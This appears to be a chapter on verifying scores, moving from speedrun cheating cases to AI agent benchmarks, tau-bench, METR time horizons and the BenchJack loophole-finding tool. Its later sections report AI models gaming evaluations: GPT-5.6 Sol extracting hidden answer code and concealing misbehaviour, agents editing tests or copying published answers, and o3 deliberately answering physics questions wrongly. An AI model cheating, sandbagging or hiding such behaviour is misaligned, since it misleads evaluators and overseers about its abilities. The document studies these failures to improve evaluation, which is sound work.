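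The calculations assume that the console works normally. TechRaptor reports that Twin Galaxies asked the electronics expert Ben Heck to work with Rogers on real hardware to see whether 5.51 was possible under any circumstances. They couldn't reproduce it.

In 2018, Twin Galaxies removed all of Rogers's scores and banned him from its leaderboards. According to Kotaku's *Guinness Officially Nixes Todd Rogers' Dragster Records*, Guinness removed his records the next day, including the one for longest-standing video game record. Guinness World Records explained that Twin Galaxies had verified that title using information from Activision. The respected places that had listed the record therefore all relied on one original source.

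Rogers maintains he achieved the time in front of Activision staff. David Crane, who designed Dragster, told Kotaku that he had seen Rogers play and did not doubt the claimed scores, but could no longer remember them. His recollection is good evidence that Rogers was an excellent player, but only weak evidence for a difference of 0.06 seconds. Koziel did not accuse Rogers of cheating, because the code can't show whether the cause was cheating, faulty hardware or a race that never took place.

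### Test the luck

Some results are possible but would take extraordinary luck. In October 2020, the popular YouTuber Dream submitted a Minecraft speedrun that was the fifth fastest in its category. To reach the game's final boss, a player needs up to 12 items called eyes of ender. Each is made from an ender pearl and blaze powder. Players usually get the pearls by trading gold with creatures called piglins. The powder comes from blaze rods, which enemies called blazes sometimes drop.

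The category's volunteer moderators examined six of Dream's livestreams. The Minecraft Speedrunning Team's *Dream Investigation Results* (2020) compares what happened with the probabilities in the game's files:

| Event | Attempts | Successes | Normal chance | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade gives pearls | 262 | 42 | 20/423, or 4.7% | about 12 |
| Blaze drops a rod | 305 | 211 | 50% | about 153 |

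The binomial formula gives the chance of at least *k* successes in *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p*:

P(X ≥ k) = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* attempts succeed. For example, the chance of at least 6 heads in 10 coin flips is 37.7%. The chance of at least 42 pearl trades in 262 is 5.65 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 177 billion. The chance of at least 211 rods from 305 blazes is 8.79 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 114 billion.

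These figures exaggerate the case against Dream, because people examined the streams precisely because they looked lucky. In the same way, a particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but it isn't surprising that somebody wins. The moderators therefore made four corrections, each meant to favour Dream:

- **When the data ended.** Dream stopped after a personal best, so the data might end on a lucky streak. The moderators allowed for something worse, an investigator who checks the odds after every attempt and stops when they look most suspicious.
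- **Which streams they examined.** Dream had made 11 streams of this kind, which contain 11 × 12 / 2 = 66 possible sets of consecutive streams.
- **Which player they examined.** They allowed for 1,000 runners who might have attracted the same attention.
- **Which events they examined.** They assumed that an investigator could have chosen from 10 kinds of random event, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs.

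For the streams and players, they used the chance that something happens at least once in *m* opportunities:

corrected probability = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

They applied these two corrections only to the pearls, since they had looked at the rods only because the pearls seemed suspicious.

The moderators then had to combine the two results. Multiplying the probabilities makes the results look more unusual than they are. For example, two ordinary results, each with a probability of 0.5, have a product of 0.25. Fisher's method corrects for this by converting the product, *q*, into a combined probability of q × (1 − ln q), which is about 0.60 in this example.

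| Stage of the calculation | Chance |
|---|---|
| Pearls, uncorrected | 1 in 177 billion |
| Pearls, corrected for when the data ended | 1 in 82 billion |
| Pearls, also corrected for the choice of streams | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| Pearls, also corrected for the choice of player | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Pearls and rods combined | 1 in 679 trillion |
| Combined and corrected for the choice of events | 1 in 7.5 trillion |

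The last figure is an upper limit on the chance that anyone in the Minecraft speedrunning community would ever be this lucky with an unmodified game. The chance that Dream was innocent is a different number, because it also depends on how plausible the other explanations are. The moderators read the code to check one of these, a fault in the game's random numbers. Trades and rod drops get their random numbers in different ways, so a single fault was unlikely to affect both. Other top runners also had much more ordinary luck.

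Dot Esports and Vice's *Huge 'Minecraft' Streamer 'Dream' Embroiled in Bizarre Speedrunning Scandal* (2021) mistakenly gave 1 in 177 billion as the moderators' final result. That is the uncorrected figure for the pearls alone.

Dream objected that the moderators had cherry-picked the data by leaving out five other streams and thousands of runs played offline. The correction for 11 streams already accounts for those five. Bad luck offline would not make the good luck on the streams any more likely, and viewers could not have picked out lucky offline runs they never saw.

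Dream also published a response by an unnamed statistician, who argued that the probabilities did not completely rule out chance. The moderators rejected most of it but thought it at least arguable that they should have allowed for 37 kinds of random event instead of 10. That would give 37 × 36 = 1,332 pairs and raise the final probability to about 1 in 510 billion. Also applying the corrections for streams and players to the rods would raise it only to about 1 in 11 million, so the conclusion doesn't depend on these choices.

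The moderators had asked to see Dream's folder of game modifications, but he said he had deleted it. In May 2021, he admitted that a banned modification had been active during about six streams. He said he had not known this at the time (quoted in Kotaku Australia). The admission confirmed the moderators' main conclusion, that the game had different odds, but the statistics can't show whether Dream knew.

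### Reconstruct the run

A run may also leave enough information for others to reconstruct it. In 2009, Maciej Maselewski, known as Groobo, submitted a 3:12 speedrun of Diablo, a game in which the player fights through 16 dungeon levels. It was a *segmented* run, in which the player records the game in parts and can retry each one. All the parts should come from the same playthrough. Speed Demos Archive accepted the run after a review that mostly discussed video quality, and Guinness listed it as a record.

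In 2024, a group of speedrunners and programmers used Groobo's Diablo speedrun as a starting point for a tool-assisted version and noticed inconsistencies in it. *Analysis of Groobo's Diablo WR Speedrun*, by Cecil and Brown, describes the investigation that followed.

Diablo calculates its random-looking dungeons from the date and time, to the second, at which the player starts a new game. That time determines the layout of all 16 levels for the whole playthrough. The game accepts dates from 1970 to 2038, so there are about 2.2 billion possible sets of dungeons.

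The investigators copied the floor tile layout from the video and had a program compare it with every possible dungeon. No start time produced the whole sequence of levels, but they found exact matches for 13 of the 16 levels in games started between 22 and 24 December 2008. Only levels 7 and 8 came from the same game. Cecil and Brown conclude that the video combined at least 13 playthroughs.

Other details conflict. A ring appears in the character's inventory, disappears and comes back. The title screen belongs to version 1.09, but the main menu belongs to version 1.00. The run uses a glitch that the makers had removed by version 1.07. On level 9, the monsters' starting positions match only games started in 2056 or 2074, which the unmodified game doesn't allow.

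The investigators then replayed the final fight. They estimated from the video that the character was at experience level 12, at which a fireball does at most 45.5 points of damage to the final enemy, Diablo. Diablo has 833 points of health:

833 / 45.5 ≈ 18.3

At least 19 fireballs are therefore necessary, and Groobo used exactly 19. Each would have had to do 43.8 points of damage on average, very close to the maximum. The replay used the same dungeon and moves but stopped matching the video after 1.5 seconds. It matched exactly only when the investigators raised the fireballs' damage to that of a level 26 character. This is strong evidence that someone had altered the game, because the replay tests the whole fight, not just the final count.

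Groobo replied that the run was "segmented/spliced" and that he had never presented it as anything else. Cecil and Brown accept that he may not have meant to deceive anyone. But a segmented run still has to come from one playthrough, and splicing doesn't explain the altered damage. Speed Demos Archive removed all of Groobo's Diablo runs in September 2024 and offered to reconsider if he provided concrete evidence. Guinness said only that it had passed the matter to its records team, and it still listed the run when Cecil and Brown finished their account.

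The investigators later made a tool-assisted run that took 1:46 in a single game by the archive's timing method, so calculating the best possible time would not have exposed the 3:12 run. The best legitimate human run that Cecil and Brown report, on a dungeon chosen in advance, took 4:36 by the same method.

False records can also discourage honest players. PC Gamer's *Diablo speedrun sleuths proved its 15 year world record was fake* quotes Cecil as saying that people stopped attempting the category because nobody could match Groobo's time. A false AI score could similarly lead researchers to abandon a good method because it seems worse by comparison.

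### Impossible and corrected Atari scores

AI researchers can compare a suspicious score with the best possible result too. The Atlantis score of 2,311,815, which Toromanoff and colleagues judged almost certainly wrong, came from the paper that introduced Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used training method. To reach that score in 30 minutes, the program would have needed about 77,000 points a minute:

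2,311,815 / 30 ≈ 77,060

This is weaker evidence than the Dragster analysis, because Toromanoff and colleagues did not calculate a limit from the game's code.

The most likely explanation is an honest mistake about the time limit. The researchers who developed C51, another Atari program, made the same kind of mistake and added a correction to a later version of their paper. The high score may be genuine but come from a longer game.

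### Verified and self-reported scores

An organisation that runs the test itself can prevent many of these problems. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* separates Verified results, which the foundation has checked, from Community results, which developers report themselves. A self-reported score can be accurate, but the reader has to trust the developer's account of the run or repeat the run.

Recordings make some of that trust unnecessary. Because ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, anyone with the game and a complete recording can replay the moves and check the score. This is much easier than reconstructing the Diablo run from a video, because the recording contains the moves themselves.

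However, a replay doesn't show where the moves came from. The program that scores 100% on the public games by copying human moves would pass this check. Running a model on unpublished games rules out simple copying, but the foundation still can't see everything the developer did before submitting the model, such as how many versions it tried.

ARC Prize marks some results as "preview", meaning they are unofficial and may come from incomplete testing. It also counts missing answers as wrong. This prevents a model from raising its score by skipping hard tasks, but it can also make a technical failure look like a lack of ability.

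A leaderboard can be accurate and still leave out important results. In July 2026, ARC Prize's page showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That rule would have excluded GPT-6 Astra's $17,332 run, even though the score was real.

### A real score can still be misleading

Verification shows that a player got a score under the stated rules, but not that the score measures what the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, the program that stood idle in Tennis really did get the best score.

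A failed check also doesn't show that the player lacks ability. Dream's modification gave him more pearls and rods, but he still had to find his way through the world and win the final fight. We can't tell from the rejected run how fast he would have been with normal luck. Evaluators should likewise discard a false AI score and test the system again, rather than give the system a zero.

### What to publish with a score

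A result should identify the exact versions of the game, AI system and harness. The Diablo investigators found contradictions partly because different versions of the game display different dates and contain different glitches. If a company updates its model often, the result should include the model's full version name and the test date as well as the product name.

The settings belong in the report because they can matter as much as the method. Toromanoff and colleagues used stricter conditions for Rainbow, which lowered its median score by 1.59 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and the much older DQN when both trained under the same conditions. A reader who didn't know the settings could easily attribute a higher score to years of progress when it came from an easier test.

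Full logs should include every observation and action, any random seeds, the model's messages and tool use, and any crashes, restarts or human help. Publishing logs from private games would reveal the games, so a tester may need to give the logs to an independent auditor or wait to publish them until the games are retired.

Readers need to know the number of attempts to judge how much of a score may be due to selection. Suppose a system averages 60 points and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. If its developer runs it ten times and reports only the best result, that result will average about 68. Toromanoff and colleagues avoid this by averaging 100 consecutive games at points in training fixed in advance, instead of reporting the best version of the program. They also disclose that they trained each program only once on most games, because one pass through the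 whole benchmark takes about a year of computing on one graphics chip.

The record should also include failed runs, since they can reveal problems that can't be seen in a successful run alone. The Minecraft moderators had hundreds of trades and blaze kills to count because Dream had broadcast his failed attempts. If they had seen only one run, in which 3 of 20 trades gave pearls, nobody would have had a good reason to question it. That rate is close to the suspicious rate on the streams, but an honest player would do at least that well about once in 15 runs.

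## Using the same checks on AI benchmarks that are not games

Benchmarks of practical work usually test an *agent*, an AI model that acts through software tools. The agent might repair a program, find information on websites or deal with a customer, and an automatic grader checks the result. This grader can have gaps, just as a game's scoring rule can.

### The agent that did nothing

Tau-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, tests AI agents on customer service. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a written policy. Some customers of an imaginary airline ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the database is unchanged.

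In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. Like the idle player in Atari Tennis, it avoided mistakes by never taking part. Doing nothing scores much lower on the retail version of the test because only 6% of those tasks are impossible.

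Some later models also scored below 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores of 30% for GPT-5 and 54% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 would still be more useful to an airline than an agent that never replies. The total score combines two abilities, refusing improper requests and carrying out proper ones, and an empty response gets full marks for the first.

Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of *task validity*, because an agent can pass without having the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* fails when the grader misjudges the result. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example from WebArena, a test of using websites. Asked how long a route would take, an agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the grader accepted it even though the correct answer was 63 minutes.

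Reporting the refusal tasks separately would expose the do-nothing agent. The problem is still relevant to the benchmark's successor, tau2-bench, whose refusal tasks are where grading the outcome and grading the agent's behaviour give different results, according to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026).

### Human time as a baseline

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares them with people using a measure called the *50% time horizon*. This is how long people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The comparison therefore depends on which people were timed and which of their attempts count.

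METR's standard analysis averages the times of successful human attempts, much as the ARC-AGI-3 baseline uses only people who finished a level. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could become about 4 or 23 hours.

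The trend is more reliable. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, so that possible bias remains.

Equal steps on this scale also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

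### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR had to decide how to treat runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

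The estimate changed greatly with the treatment of these runs:

| Cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Counting the runs as successes resembles an any% speedrun category, which allows glitches, while counting them as failures is closer to a glitchless category. But a speedrunner whose run breaks the rules can try again without the glitch, whereas METR's method records a failure on a task that Sol might have been able to solve honestly. The 11.3-hour figure may therefore understate Sol's ability.

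Discarding the runs avoids that assumption but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. A better test would close the loopholes and run Sol again on the same tasks.

How cheating is scored affects which model appears to be ahead. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a horizon of at least 16 hours. Sol's estimate is lower than that if cheating counts as failure and higher under the other two treatments. METR does not consider any of Sol's three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the leading models of the time.

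### Finding loopholes before the test

METR found the cheating after Sol had run. Benchmark makers can also look for loopholes beforehand, which is the purpose of BenchJack, a tool that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* It directs an AI coding agent through three stages:

1. **Map the test.** The agent works out how the benchmark runs, what a model under test can reach, and how the grader awards points.
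2. **Look for flaws.** It checks for eight known kinds, such as answers stored where a model can read them, or a grader that relies on results a model can alter.
3. **Prove that they matter.** It builds an exploit and runs it through the official test procedure. The exploit can use only the information and actions available to a model under test, and it must score points without solving the tasks.

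The last stage is necessary because many flaws are harmless by themselves. Internet access, for example, doesn't help a model cheat if nothing useful is online.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks of software, web and computer work. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how much they distort a score, since one that affects every task can make the score meaningless, while dozens that affect one task each may barely change it.

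The researchers then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. KataGo's defences similarly held against the old attack but lost to a new one. Some benchmarks ran the agent and the grader in the same environment, and fixing that would require a redesign.

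The researchers repeated the cycle on the four benchmarks that responded well. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks in AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro were exploitable, and no tasks in WebArena or OSWorld were.

"None" here means none that BenchJack could exploit. The attacking and repairing agents both ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so they may have missed the same flaws. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the attacker's budget. Testers might, for instance, treat a benchmark as effectively secure if an agent told to cheat has failed after spending $10,000. A failed attack doesn't guarantee that the benchmark is secure, but the stated budget helps readers judge how hard the testers tried to exploit it.

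### How often cheating changes a score

BenchJack's results show what a determined attacker could do, which may be very different from what models do in ordinary tests. In July 2026, Shao and colleagues published an audit of 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. As with the maze map earlier, a suspicious action matters only if it affects the submitted work and earns credit.

In some runs, an agent opened a file it was not supposed to have but did not use it, so Shao and colleagues did not count those runs. But a score can be wrong even when the agent has done nothing suspicious. The grader for WildClawBench, a test of long practical tasks, gave full marks to an empty submission.

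Shao and colleagues found misleading credit in 331 of 494 successful runs (67.0%) on Frontier Science, which sets research problems based on published papers, and in 24 of 36 runs (66.7%) on AutoLab, which tests research and optimisation. No other benchmark had a rate above 21.7%, and several had no cases.

The audit found 431 cases, or 18% of the runs, but more than three-quarters of them came from Frontier Science. In the other benchmarks, the rate was 100 in 1,891 runs, or 5.3%. Neither rate can be applied to agent benchmarks in general, because for five benchmarks the researchers examined only runs that already looked suspicious.

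On Frontier Science, agents typically found the paper behind the problem and copied its answer. Runs that closely matched the source averaged 0.850, compared with 0.403 for the others, so the gap formula gives 0.447. The score could support a claim that agents can find the right paper, which is a useful research skill, but not the intended claim that they can work out the answer independently.

A language model made the initial judgements. When the researchers compared its judgements with human labels on a sample from Frontier Science, it had identified 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones. The reported number of copied solutions is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

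The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, also found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. In Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a secret string, agents often tried to guess the string but never succeeded. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents have to fix real software bugs, some edited the tests that would judge their work. The benchmark restores those tests before grading, so the edits had no effect.

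OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault. This raised its score by about one percentage point, although BenchJack could exploit nearly every task in the benchmark. However, CAISI tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and METR's experience with Sol shows that a newer model may use loopholes often enough to make its score unusable.

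### NIST's advice to evaluators

CAISI counts behavior as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intention, whether or not the model knew it was doing anything wrong. Its three main recommendations in 2025 were to review the records of what agents did, to close loopholes and state clear rules, and to agree on the conditions for each benchmark.

AI reviewers can search far more records than people can. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, then had people check the results and refine the instructions. The reviewers became more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what they should and should not flag. CAISI also combined the judgements of several models and used their disagreements to find unclear rules.

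**Closing loopholes.** CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline, though it lets agents install software and visit approved sites during hacking tests. It notes that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks. But if an agent will have internet access in actual use, an offline test may understate how well it will perform.

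**Stating rules.** Rules can also be too strict. An earlier CAISI prompt told agents not to look up further details about a software weakness they were supposed to exploit. This seemed to rule out downloading the software's source code, which human security researchers often do. The new prompt allows agents to download the code but forbids looking up ready-made attacks. It also warns that causing the required effect without exploiting that weakness counts as a failure. CAISI advises evaluators to enforce every rule they state, because otherwise a model can gain by ignoring one.

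CAISI had been allowing internet access when it ran SWE-bench Verified, and it had to read other testers' published records to learn that they did not. Benchmark makers can prevent such mismatches by specifying the tools, access and rules that every tester should use.

### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Koziel could calculate the fastest possible time in Dragster because a game's code contains all its rules, but nobody can calculate the best possible software repair. Tests can check whether a repaired program works in certain cases, but code that passes may still not be good enough to use. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests.

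Open-ended work is even harder to grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In one METR task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This result depends on expert judgement, and replaying the models' actions would not show whether the experts were right.

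Exact replays are often impossible because practical tasks depend on things that change. OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer, sends agents to real websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, and that a leading open agent's score on that section was 28 percentage points too low. Security tests also become outdated as people fix the software and publish the answers. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest replacing some tasks regularly and keeping others fixed, so that testers can compare results over time.

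In security tests, an agent can cheat by using the same skill the test is meant to measure. An agent asked to find a weakness in a program may find an easier one in the test itself, which shows some skill at hacking but perhaps not enough to break into the intended target. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend planting random secret values in places an honest agent has no reason to look. If one of these values turns up in an agent's work, the testers know that it looked where it shouldn't have and can reject the score.

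A glitch that ends Super Mario World early harms nobody, but an agent that disables a check at work may leave its employer with faulty software. Testers therefore need to report even failed attempts to cheat. Under Shao and colleagues' rule, a failed attempt doesn't make the score misleading, but it is still evidence of how the system behaves.

METR accordingly treats Sol's cheating and its concealment of misbehaviour as findings about the model. It was somewhat reassured that people had noticed the behaviour, since this suggests they would also notice more dangerous tendencies. A sharp fall in detected cheating would therefore not necessarily be good news, because a later model might have learned to avoid detection instead of behaving better.

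A bad test can also underestimate a model's ability. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in METR's software tasks that caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Missing tools are another common cause, and adding them often improves performance by more than 10%. A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it would be penalised for doing too well.

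### An audit of one score

Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, scored 54% on tau-bench's airline tasks. An airline might conclude that the model can handle about half of its customers' requests. Researchers have examined this benchmark closely enough to test that conclusion.

The first problem is that the scoring rule lets an agent pass 19 of the 50 tasks by doing nothing. Opus scored 54%, which means it passed 27 tasks. If it passed all 19, it passed only 8 of the other 31, or 26%. If it passed none of the 19, it passed 27 of the other 31, or 87%. The airline can't tell from the total score where Opus falls in this range.

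The claim also lacks a human baseline. A trained employee might pass nearly every task, or might fail many because the tasks are faulty. All 14 models on the leaderboard used the same general-purpose harness, which helps in comparing them, but an airline would probably build its own system with different tools and instructions.

Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 tasks and found errors in 25. Nine had an official answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. Since only 25 tasks were sound, at least 2 of Opus's 27 passes were on faulty tasks.

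They then measured how much these errors had lowered the scores of 13 models, using a stricter score called pass^5. It estimates how often an agent would succeed in five attempts out of five:

pass^5 = average over tasks of C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

Here *n* is the number of attempts at a task, *c* is the number that succeeded, and C counts the ways to choose five attempts. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts scores 56 / 252, or 22%, on that task.

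Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models must therefore have averaged only 1.6% on the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues removed:

(50 × 20.8 − 25 × 40.0) / 25 = 1.6

Selection could explain part of this increase. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost every model failed, and removing such tasks raises the average score even if some were hard rather than faulty. However, they checked each task by hand, and another team had independently found many of the same errors, so the faults probably explain most of the increase.

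Removing the faulty tasks doesn't stop an agent from scoring points by doing nothing, and it may make the problem worse. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the policy. If the correct outcome in all 13 is an unchanged database, an agent that does nothing would score 52%, above the models' average of 40.0%.

Tailoring is hard to rule out because the tasks are public and a model may have seen them in training. Hostile customers are a more immediate concern. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often the customer in those 13 tasks talked an agent into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo granted these about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass^5 scores. The airline can likewise tell little from Opus's 54% about how the model would respond to a persistent customer.

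The record looks sound, since the leaderboard's makers ran the tests themselves. But with only 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, which gives a range of 40% to 68%. Opus 4.1's 10-point lead over Opus 4 could be due to chance.

Opus 4.1 passed 27 of 50 simulated tasks, some of them faulty, with one harness. This result is too narrow to support the claim that the model can handle half of the airline's customer requests, so the airline should reject that claim.

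A better test would start by checking every task. This is practical, since *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer customer service benchmark, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand before including them and found 101 that needed correction. The airline could then run the model several times in its own system, alongside an agent that does nothing. The airline would need separate results for requests the model should carry out and requests it should refuse, and a count of how often customers talked the model into breaking the policy.
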